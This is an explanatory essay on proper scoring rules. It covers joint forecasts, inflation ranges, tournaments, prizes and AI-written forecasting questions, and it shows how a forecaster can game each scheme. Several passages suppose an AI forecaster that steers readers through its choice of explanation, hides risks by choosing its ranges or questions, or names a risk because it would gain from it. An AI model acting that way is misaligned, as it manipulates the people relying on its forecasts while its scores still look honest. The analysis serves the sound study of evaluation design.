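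The questioner can close the gap by scoring the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, so that the claim about dependence affects the reward. The two suppliers have four combinations: both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, and neither fails. A forecaster that believes the suppliers always fail together puts 50% on "both" and 50% on "neither". If it claims independence, it puts 25% on each combination, and each probability is 0.25 away from what it believes. This lowers its expected Brier score, summed over the four outcomes, by 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and its expected log score by ln 2, or about 0.69.

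The number of possible combinations doubles with each added event. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Asking only about pairs requires fewer questions, since twenty events form 190 pairs, but the probabilities of pairs don't fully determine those of larger combinations. For example, three events can each have a 50% chance, and each pair a 25% chance of happening together, while the chance of all three happening is anywhere from 0 to 25%.

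A long list also weakens the Brier score. Suppose ten events are independent and each has a 50% chance. If the forecaster reports 60% for one of them, it expects to lose 0.01 when that event has its own Brier score. Under a single Brier score for all 1,024 combinations, it expects to lose only about 0.00004. The log score doesn't fade in this way, because the logarithm of a joint probability is a sum:

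ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A).

The same misreport therefore lowers the expected log score by 0.020 whether the questioner scores the event alone or the whole combination. Because the score is a sum over events, the forecaster also doesn't have to list every combination. The forecaster can instead supply a model that gives the probability of each event given the outcomes of the earlier ones, and the score uses one number per event. Language models already assign probabilities to sentences this way, one token at a time. The forecaster must commit to the model before the first outcome is known, and users may have to run it many times to find the probability they want.

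The Brier score doesn't need the list either, if the forecaster can draw random samples from its distribution. The forecaster draws two samples, gets a point for each that matches what happened, and loses a point if they match each other. On average, the total equals the Brier score plus 1. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of sampling to score short sequences of tokens. With many possible events, though, exact matches become so rare that the estimate needs a huge number of samples.

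For a single decision, the questioner can ask about the combination of events that matters. The factory's owner needs to ask one more question, how likely both suppliers are to fail, and score the answer separately with a proper scoring rule.

Scoring forecasts separately doesn't directly penalise contradictions between them either. A model's forecasts will be consistent if its beliefs are consistent and it reports them honestly, but training guarantees neither. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. When Chandak and colleagues compared their model's forecasts before and after training, violations of the rules that link the probabilities of two events to that of their combination had fallen by 75%, but mismatches between the forecasts for an event and its opposite had grown by 46%.

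### Reasons that don't affect the score

Models usually give reasons, caveats and advice with their answers. Under RLCR, two reports with the same answer and the same confidence earn the same reward, regardless of the rest of the text. A report that gives a company a 40% chance of bankruptcy could attribute the risk to the company's debts or to its managers, and readers might respond by cutting spending or by replacing the managers. A forecaster that prefers one of these responses can choose its explanation to encourage it without losing any reward.

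Training affects the text indirectly, because better reasoning can lead to better answers and confidences, but this link is weak. In the mathematics runs, RLCR cut the calibration error sharply, but the model's discussions of its uncertainty remained generic and often didn't refer to any step of the solution. The team had to show the model 500 examples written by a larger model to get more specific discussions.

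Chandak and colleagues give an example of a correct forecast with a false explanation. Their model was asked who would give Harvard a week in July 2025 to hand over records on its exchange visitors. It named Marco Rubio with 70% confidence and scored 0.91. Its explanation stated that Rubio was already Secretary of State in 2024, but he took office in January 2025, and the error did not lower the score. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their study because it is unclear how to grade them.

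### Proper scores for text

One way to score text is to turn it into a list of claims. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) introduced such a method, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, developed it to score students' reviews of each other's homework. The method treats an instructor's review of the same homework as the truth.

1. A language model condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
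2. The language model reads the student's review and records whether it agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. Silence counts as a report of how often the point is true across the class.
3. A proper scoring rule compares each recorded opinion with the instructor's, and the total is the student's score.

The resulting scoring rule is proper if the language model reads the instructor's reviews correctly and misreads a student's opinion less than half the time. Even if it misreads students more often, a student who knows nothing can't expect to beat the score for saying "I don't know". Lu and colleagues then adjusted the rule for each point to match the instructors' grades, while keeping it proper. Across 516 reviews from two university courses, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those grades, compared with 0.29 for the best version without the adjustment.

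The guarantee covers only the points on the list, so a student can write anything else without affecting the score. The method also scores each point separately, so it has the same gap as the two separate supplier forecasts.

An alternative is to compare the whole text with a reference text. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested such measures on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They rewrote the texts without adding information, for instance by appending empty sentences or exaggerating every claim, and checked whether the scores rose. Scores from language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but could be inflated this way.

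Measures based on mutual information resisted manipulation better. Mutual information is the amount that one text reveals about another, and no rewriting can increase it unless the writer learns something new about the reference. In practice, a program has to estimate it. If the estimate's average error is at most ε for every rewriting, a manipulator can gain at most 2ε, but Xu and colleagues warn that ε may be large for unusual texts. Even under this guarantee, a rewriting that keeps all the information but shifts the emphasis can still score as well as the original, so the writer still has discretion over emphasis.

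Both approaches need a trustworthy text for comparison. There is seldom one for a forecast's explanation, because the outcome shows whether the company went bankrupt but usually not whether the forecaster's reasons were right. Developers could delete everything except the answer and the confidence before anyone reads the report, but readers then couldn't check the reasoning. Even a short answer leaves a little freedom in wording, since the judge in Chandak and colleagues' system accepts "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same answer.

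## An inflation forecast with categories the forecaster chooses

Inflation could turn out to be almost any number, so somebody has to divide the possible values into ranges before an economist can give each range a probability. In surveys of professional forecasters, the organisers choose the ranges.

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters dates from 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter, economists give the probability that the increase in a broad price index will be within each of several ranges. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021), the survey used 15 ranges until 1981, then six, then ten from 1992. In 1990, one range covered everything from 2% to 3.9%. Since 2014, four ranges have covered that span, while a single range for 4% or more has replaced the previous five.

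In May 2026 the Philadelphia Fed's panel expected consumer prices to rise at an annual rate of 6.0% that quarter, up from 2.7% in the previous survey. The broad index is a different measure, but if it rose 6.0% over a year, that would fall in the same range as a rise of 12%.

The European Central Bank runs a similar survey for the euro area. In October 2024, the ECB (2024) replaced ranges such as 1.5–1.9% and 2.0–2.4% with ranges centred on its 2% target, such as 1.8–2.2%. Suppose a forecaster thought inflation was equally likely to be 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% or 2.2%. It would have reported 40% and 60% for two neighbouring ranges under the old system, and 100% for a single range under the new one. The survey's measure of forecasters' individual uncertainty fell that quarter, and the ECB said the new ranges might partly explain this.

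### Ranges that the forecaster draws

Now suppose the forecaster chooses the ranges. It believes inflation has a 20% chance of being below 2%, a 50% chance of being between 2% and 3%, a 20% chance of being between 3% and 4%, and a 10% chance of being above 4%. The table shows its expected score for an honest report under five choices of ranges. The Brier score here adds up the squared gaps over all the ranges.

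| Ranges | Honest report | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20%, 50%, 20%, 10% | −1.22 | −0.66 |
| Split at 3% | 70%, 30% | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| Split at 2% | 20%, 80% | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Split at 4% | 90%, 10% | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| One range | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Every report in the table is truthful, and honest reporting is best under each choice of ranges. But the forecaster expects a higher score from coarse, lopsided ranges than from informative ones. It expects the highest score from a single range that covers everything, which reveals nothing. If the questioner insists on at least two ranges, the forecaster can split them at 10% or 20%, where it is almost certain which side inflation will fall on.

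A reader who sees only the split at 3% learns that inflation has a 30% chance of exceeding 3%. The risk of inflation above 4% could be anything from 0 to 30%. A pension fund that would buy insurance if that risk exceeded 15% can't tell whether to buy it. A forecaster could hide the risk by choosing this split, and its expected score would be 0.61 higher than with the full list.

Questioners sometimes choose a coarse split themselves. In one question of its September 2026 survey of financial analysts, the ECB (2026) asks only for the probabilities that inflation will be below and above 2%. With the beliefs in the example, the answer is 20% and 80%.

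### What merged ranges leave out

The rule that splits the log score of a combination of events into a sum, known as the chain rule, also shows exactly what the forecaster gains by merging ranges. To land between 3% and 4%, inflation must exceed 3% and then, given that it does, stay below 4%, so

ln P(3 to 4%) = ln P(above 3%) + ln P(3 to 4%, given above 3%).

With the forecaster's numbers, this is ln 0.2 = ln 0.3 + ln ⅔, or −1.61 = −1.20 − 0.41. If inflation is 3.5%, a forecaster that gave probabilities for all four ranges scores −1.61, while one that split only at 3% scores −1.20. The second forecaster avoids the 0.41 penalty because it didn't forecast the finer ranges.

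The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so merging ranges can't lower the log score, whatever inflation turns out to be. On average, the full score splits into

−1.22 = −0.61 − 0.42 − 0.19.

The first number on the right is the score for the split at 3%. The second comes from dividing the lower side at 2%, and the third from dividing the upper side at 4%.

The blurred rain forecasts lost points because the questioner had fixed the outcomes. A forecaster that merges ranges hides information and scores better.

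### Comparison with an uninformed forecast

A questioner can partly correct for this by subtracting the score of a uniform forecast, which gives every range the same probability. That forecast scores −ln 4, or −1.39, with four ranges and −ln 2, or −0.69, with two. The correction removes the reward for using a single range, because a forecaster who does so ties with the uniform forecast. It still favours the split at 4%, as the middle column shows.

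| Ranges | Expected advantage over a uniform forecast | Expected advantage over a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Split at 3% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Split at 2% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Split at 4% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| One range | 0 | 0 |

With two ranges, the uniform forecast gives inflation above 4% a probability of 50%, so it is easy to beat. A forecaster could make it even easier to beat by adding unlikely ranges. If one range covers everything below 20% and 99 narrow ranges lie above it, a forecaster that is sure inflation will stay below 20% beats the uniform forecast by ln 100, or 4.6.

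The last column uses a better baseline, a reference forecast that the questioner fixes before the forecaster draws any ranges. Here the reference puts 25% in each of the four original ranges, so it gives 75% to inflation below 4%, however the forecaster divides the rest. By the chain rule, merging ranges can no longer raise the expected advantage over this baseline, and the full list is the best choice in the table.

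Some discretion remains, because merging ranges does not worsen the score when the forecaster and the reference give those ranges the same relative chances. A forecaster whose probabilities were 15% for 3–4% and 15% for above 4% could merge the two without penalty. The questioner can remove this discretion by listing the ranges and requiring a probability for each.

### A score for every threshold

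The questioner can also dispense with ranges and ask for the whole curve F(x), the probability that inflation will be at most x. The continuous ranked probability score applies the Brier score to this curve at every threshold. As a reward, it is

−∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where y is the inflation that occurs and 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise.

With only three thresholds, at 2%, 3% and 4%, the forecaster believes inflation has a 20%, 70% and 90% chance of staying at or below them. If it reports those probabilities, its expected Brier scores are −0.16, −0.21 and −0.09, which total −0.46. The continuous version includes every threshold. The score at each threshold is strictly proper, so the forecaster does best by reporting its real probability at all of them. If it reports F when it believes P, its expected score is lower by ∫(F(x) − P(x))² dx than if it had reported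 P.

The continuous score also takes account of how far the forecast is from the outcome. Under the log score with four ranges, a forecast gets the same score whether inflation turns out to be 4.1% or 9%. Under the continuous score, a forecaster who is certain of 2.5% loses 1.6 points if inflation is 4.1% and 6.5 points if it is 9%.

Hiding a small risk still lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly. Suppose the forecaster believes that probability is spread evenly within each range, and that the lowest range runs from 1% to 2% and the highest from 4% to 6%. Its honest report has an expected score of −0.563. If it moves the 10% probability it assigns to inflation above 4% into the range from 3% to 4%, so that its report rules out inflation above 4%, its expected score falls by only 0.01. Under the log score with the four original ranges, the same false report would have an expected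 score of minus infinity.

A questioner who cares about high inflation can give high thresholds more weight. The score remains strictly proper as long as every threshold keeps some weight. If thresholds above 4% count ten times as much, the loss from hiding the risk rises from 0.01 to 0.07.

### How the list affects people's probabilities

Fixing the list protects the questioner from a forecaster's choice of ranges, but the list can also change what people believe. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards equal shares across the listed categories. They suggest that people start by giving each category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis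 showed it.

Suppose a forecaster believes that inflation has a 10% chance of exceeding 4%, but shifts its reported probabilities 30% of the way towards an equal probability for every range. If it splits the outcomes into two ranges at 4%, it reports a 22% chance of inflation above 4%. With the four original ranges it reports 14.5%, and with ten ranges, only one of them above 4%, it reports 10%. A scoring rule can't correct this if the forecaster has come to believe the shifted number.

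The wording of a question can have the same effect without any list. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others how likely the hottest day of the week was to be Sunday. Answers to the first question leaned towards one half and answers to the second towards one seventh. Ding and Feldman repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. Espinosa (2025) reports in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that they found the effect in most of the scenarios, though it was usually weaker than in the original experiments.

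### What rounding costs

A questioner must also decide how finely a forecaster may state each probability. US intelligence agencies often use phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely", each of which covers a range of probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when stated in such phrases. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, rounded each forecast to the middle of the range it fell in, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

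The table gives the mean and median increase in the Brier penalty across the questions. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Probabilities rounded to | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal ranges (2015 US guidelines) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
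| Three equal ranges | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal ranges | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' penalties rose most in percentage terms partly because they were so small to begin with. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 1% chance expects a Brier penalty of 0.0099. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven ranges, adds about 0.004, an increase of nearly 40%. Rounding to the ranges in the US guidelines adds less because the lowest range stops at 5%.

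Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal ranges each person could use before finer distinctions stopped improving the score. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, more than the seven in the guidelines but far fewer than the 101 whole percentages. Many forecasters round without being told to. Almost half of the forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) reports clear evidence of rounding in professional economists' probabilities of a fall in output, but little in their forecasts of inflation itself.

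A coarse scale also restores some of the discretion that a strictly proper rule removes. If the questioner accepts only multiples of 10%, a forecaster that believes the probability is 45% has the same expected Brier score whether it reports 40% or 50%, because each is five points from its belief. It can then choose the report that leads to the decision it prefers. With whole percentages, rounding to the nearest one changes the report by at most half a point, which lowers the expected score by at most 0.000025.

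### Which inflation, and who decides

Even a forecast of the whole curve requires someone to define inflation. The Philadelphia Fed compares the average of the broad price index in one year with its average in the year before. For core consumer prices, it compares the fourth quarter of one year with that of the previous year. Suppose an index stands at 100, 102, 104 and 106 in the four quarters of one year and then stays at 106 throughout the next. Inflation in the second year is 2.9% by the first method and zero by the second.

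A forecaster allowed to choose the method would usually choose yearly averages. These leave it less uncertain because it already has the first year's figures at the start of the second, and averaging smooths out some of what happens later. It would also choose smaller units, because the continuous ranked probability score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. Forecasting the average monthly rate instead of the annual rate would cut every penalty to about a twelfth.

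Inflation has an official statistic, but whether many other events happened depends on the meaning of an ordinary word. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket discovered this in 2025, when they bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. The rule, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, required an authentic photograph or video from between 22 May and 30 June. "A consensus of credible reporting" would settle the question, but the rule didn't define a suit.

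At a NATO summit in late June, Zelensky wore what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* noted that several major news outlets called the outfit a suit, while some traders insisted it wasn't one. One participant quoted by DL News argued that the traders' opinions didn't matter, because the rule depended only on what the media believed.

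Disputes on Polymarket go to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. In May, the UMA system had already decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes on the new dispute, each with more than 92% of the voting power against "yes". The market closed as "no" on 8 July. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, traders had traded $242 million worth of bets. More than 57% of that trading came in the last six days, after the market should have been settled, when Zelensky's clothes were already known and traders were betting on the ruling.

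A strictly proper score has the same effect on a forecaster. Suppose the forecaster had thought there was a 90% chance that Zelensky would wear a jacket, a collared shirt and matching trousers, but only a 20% chance that the voters would call this a suit. If the vote determines its score, it maximizes its expected score by reporting 20%. That is an honest forecast of the vote, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know what Zelensky would wear.

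Clearer wording would reduce the gap between the event and the ruling, but it is hard to anticipate every case. In June 2026, traders on the same site disagreed about whether an interim agreement with Iran satisfied a contract that required a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

The questioner also has to prevent the forecaster from ruling on unclear cases. Otherwise, the forecaster would report 0%, rule that the event had not happened, and get a perfect Brier score.

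## Tournaments in which forecasters choose their questions

A tournament forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can raise their expected score without misreporting any probability, just as an economist can by setting the ranges for an inflation forecast.

An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.0475 on a question where it is 95% sure of the answer and −0.25 on one where it is 50% sure. Suppose a tournament has ten questions of each kind and ranks forecasters by their average score on the questions they answered. The forecaster expects an average of −0.149 if it answers all twenty questions and −0.0475 if it answers only the ten where it is 95% sure.

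Both forecasters report what they believe every time they answer, but a strictly proper rule still gives them a reason to prefer some questions over others. Answering a question raises a forecaster's expected average whenever the question's expected score is better than the forecaster's average so far. *Scoring Rules*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, also describes this incentive. A forecaster with an average of −0.10 should skip every question to which it assigns a probability between about 11% and 89%.

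Adding up the Brier scores instead of averaging them doesn't help. The scores are never positive, so a forecaster can get the best possible total by answering no questions.

### What a skipped question earns

Organisers can make every question compulsory, enter a forecast for anyone who skips one, or score each answer relative to the crowd and give zero for a skip. The table compares these approaches under the Brier score. Its last two columns show how much a forecaster expects to gain by answering instead of skipping, if it knows the crowd's forecast but keeps its own belief.

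| Forecaster's belief | Crowd's forecast | Expected Brier score | Gain if skips count as 50% | Gain if scores are relative to the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | −0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| 95% | 80% | −0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.0225 |
| 70% | 50% | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, combines the first two approaches. As Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line*, each round has 500 questions. A system must answer 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark enters 50% for any it skips. Skipping a question therefore never raises a system's expected score, and lowers it unless the system would have forecast 50% anyway.

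Compulsory questions suit software better than people, who have limited time and may know nothing about some subjects. The Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that identified the first superforecasters, gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of the group members who had answered it. Participants could therefore improve their scores by answering only the questions on which they expected to beat the median.

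Metaculus uses a similar comparison, the Peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Tournament rankings use the sum of these scores, and a skipped question counts as zero. An easy question that everyone answers with 95% gives each of them a score of zero, so a forecaster does best by choosing questions on which it knows something the others don't.

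The Peer score can also discourage useful answers. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance but thinks the others have inside information and will give well-calibrated forecasts of 90% or 10%. It expects to score 37 points below them, so it does better by skipping the question, even if its reasoning would have interested a reader.

A forecaster who is usually better than the crowd gives up many points by skipping questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, mentions a bot that lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

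Because a relative score depends on the other participants, forecasters have other ways to raise it. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and makes bad forecasts with them so that the real account looks better by comparison. A forecaster can also copy the crowd's forecast. Metaculus notes that the crowd's forecast is better than most individual ones, so it hides that forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

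Comparing forecasters with a crowd doesn't fully cancel differences in difficulty either. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price from each forecaster's score. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. This relative score differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain markets, twice the superforecasters' advantage over the market. A forecaster free to choose questions could exploit this by picking those priced near 50%, though the superforecasters' own mix of questions barely affected their result.

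### Choosing when to answer

A forecaster can also choose when to forecast. Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public site, averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days when they had an active forecast. Someone who waits until the answer is almost clear avoids the uncertain early days, although comparing their scores with the crowd's on the same days removes much of the benefit. Metaculus instead scores the time before a first forecast as zero, so anyone who expects a positive score has an incentive to start early.

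Questions that can close early can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening exactly halfway through a question's scheduled life, and otherwise can't happen at all. If the site averages a forecaster's scores over time only until the answer is known, an early forecast gets full weight when the event happens but half weight when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 20% then gets the best expected score by starting at 33%.

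Metaculus fixes this by averaging the score over the whole scheduled period and counting the score as zero after an early resolution. The first-half forecast then has the same weight whether or not the question resolves early, and 20% is again the best report. Its FAQ gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as "yes".

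### Forecasts judged after a disaster

The same distortion arises when people examine forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the attention given to economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. It also cites the trial of Italian scientists for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

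If only disasters count, the best strategy is always to predict disaster. A milder version gives disasters extra weight. When a score counts w times as much if the event happens, a forecaster with belief p does best by reporting

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If the score counts ten times as much when the event happens (w = 10), a forecaster who believes the event has a 5% chance reports 34%. This holds for every strictly proper rule, because multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same effect as changing the forecaster's probabilities.

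Lerch and colleagues use 10,000 simulated values of a quantity that averages zero to demonstrate the problem. One third of the quantity's variance is predictable. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part, while an uninformed forecaster knows only the overall distribution. An extremist knows as much as the ideal forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, a shift of two and a half times the quantity's standard deviation.

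| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on both measures among the highest 5% of outcomes. This reversal depends on how predictable the quantity is. When the ideal forecaster can predict it well, the extremist loses even on the extreme cases.

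An evaluator can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, such as by checking every forecast that put the chance of a crisis above 30%. The evaluator can also weight thresholds in advance, as with the inflation curve. When Lerch and colleagues put the weight on high thresholds, the ideal forecaster came first again. But they found that weighting had little advantage over the ordinary log score for telling good forecasts from bad ones. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighting does help when a forecast is good in the region of interest but poor elsewhere.

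### Tests on events that have already happened

AI developers face a version of this problem. Because waiting for real events is slow, they often test a model on past questions, giving it only information from before some date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of questions can then reveal the answers.

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer uses the question in a 2025 test because its answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test date can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

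Questions written from later news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by using such clues.

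### A prize for first place

Even if everyone answers the same questions and every outcome counts equally, a prize for the best score can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the probability is 80%, and the other reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, it wins only when the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance by its own estimate. If it reports 91%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance. Its expected Brier score worsens by 0.012, but the prize depends only on who scores best.

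Some forecasters choose their forecasts strategically to rank higher. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest run by the data science platform Kaggle. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns of similar strategic overconfidence on Good Judgment Open, where some rankings cover a single question or a small set.

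Adding questions doesn't solve the problem if their answers depend on a common cause. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and twenty policies each have a 90% chance of adoption if the first wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster reports 50% for each policy and scores −0.25. A bold forecaster assumes the first candidate will win and reports 90% for each policy. It averages −0.09 if that candidate wins and −0.73 otherwise. Its expected score is therefore −0.41, which is worse than the honest forecaster's, but it still has about an even chance of finishing ahead.

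If two developers bet on opposite candidates, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, so the top of the leaderboard will show which developer guessed the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models behave like this, since their forecasts are not very consistent with one another. They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

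Metaculus reduces the incentive by dividing its prize money among forecasters in proportion to the square of their total Peer scores, with nothing for negative totals. Squaring still rewards risk, especially when there are few questions. On a single question where everyone else says 50%, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a squared score of about 790 by reporting 70% and 3,270 by reporting 99%. With 100 such independent questions, the best report is only two or three percentage points above the forecaster's actual belief. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions.

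ForecastBench's main score, the Brier Index, has a related flaw. The index is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier penalty. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced it as strictly proper. A reader objected that for a single question it equals the linear reward, which isn't proper. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and added that the index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

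### Honesty by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Such a rule has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result. They solve this by drawing the winner by lottery.

Let R be a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r−y)². With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

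1/n + (1/n) × (its own R − the average R of the others).

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score. In the two-person example, the forecaster that believes the probability is 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports 80%, and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

When there are several questions, the organiser can pick one at random and hold the lottery on that question alone. Honest reporting is then still strictly best, even when the answers depend on a common cause, as in the election example.

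The drawback is that luck mostly decides the winner. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 100 people even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that for two forecasters and one event, no contest in a broad class that gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly can do better.

They also propose a version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability and the other is always ten percentage points off. The first has a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery and needs about 40,000 questions for a 98% chance of the prize. If both reported honestly on questions with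 a true probability of 50%, comparing their total Brier scores would identify the better forecaster just as reliably after about 400 questions.

### Questions written by AI

Even when someone else chooses the questions, the choice affects which forecaster ranks highest. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions whose events have a 50% probability and 50 about rare events with a 5% probability. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores −0.125 on average. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from −0.25 to −0.15 on the rest averages −0.099 and ranks higher. About half of the 6,402 questions in an early ForecastBench set came from one database of armed conflicts.

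AI systems now write such questions too. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for large companies. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 questions. Other agents graded them for quality, clarity and whether an AI could later find the answer. The team kept only the questions with top marks on all three, and had 1,499 after removing duplicates.

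A professional forecaster checked 100 of the questions and found that three should have been cancelled. The team estimates a cancellation rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% for questions on Metaculus. The agents that determined the answers made four mistakes in the same sample.

A set of clear questions can still be unbalanced. About 71% of the answers were "no", close to the rate on Metaculus. Many questions asked whether, within three months, a large institution would do something it had announced, and the answer was almost always "no". Gaza diplomacy was the subject of 8% of the questions, and elections of 2%. The agents also struggled to confirm that an obscure event hadn't happened and to search databases that required filling in a form, so filtering for answerable questions tends to favour well-publicised events.

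Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of the five models tested, at −0.134, followed by GPT-5 at −0.149. Always forecasting 29% would have scored −0.206. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro first judged the answer to each question, and a different model settled disagreements. Gemini's lead is small enough that mistaken answers could have put it first if they favoured its forecasts.

### Which risk deserves attention

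Suppose a city asks an AI to name the risk that most deserves attention next year and state its probability. The table gives the AI's honest belief and a published estimate for each of four candidate risks.

| Risk | AI's belief | Published estimate | Damage | Expected damage | Expected Brier score | Expected gain over the published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst water main | 95% | 95% | $1 million | $0.95 million | −0.0475 | 0 |
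| River flood | 30% | 25% | $100 million | $30 million | −0.21 | 0.0025 |
| Cyberattack on the hospital | 10% | 8% | $80 million | $8 million | −0.09 | 0.0004 |
| Port strike | 50% | 20% | $5 million | $2.5 million | −0.25 | 0.09 |

An AI rewarded with the Brier score for the risk it names will choose the water main. If it is rewarded for how much it outscores the published estimate, it will choose the port strike, where it disagrees most with that estimate. Neither reward leads it to name the flood, which threatens by far the most damage. A bonus for naming a risk that later happens would favour the water main again, and judging the AI only after a disaster would encourage it to exaggerate.

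The AI may also prefer one response for its own reasons. If it gained from new spending on computer security, it could name the cyberattack and truthfully give it a 10% chance. Checking that probability, even over many years, would not reveal that the AI had left out the flood.

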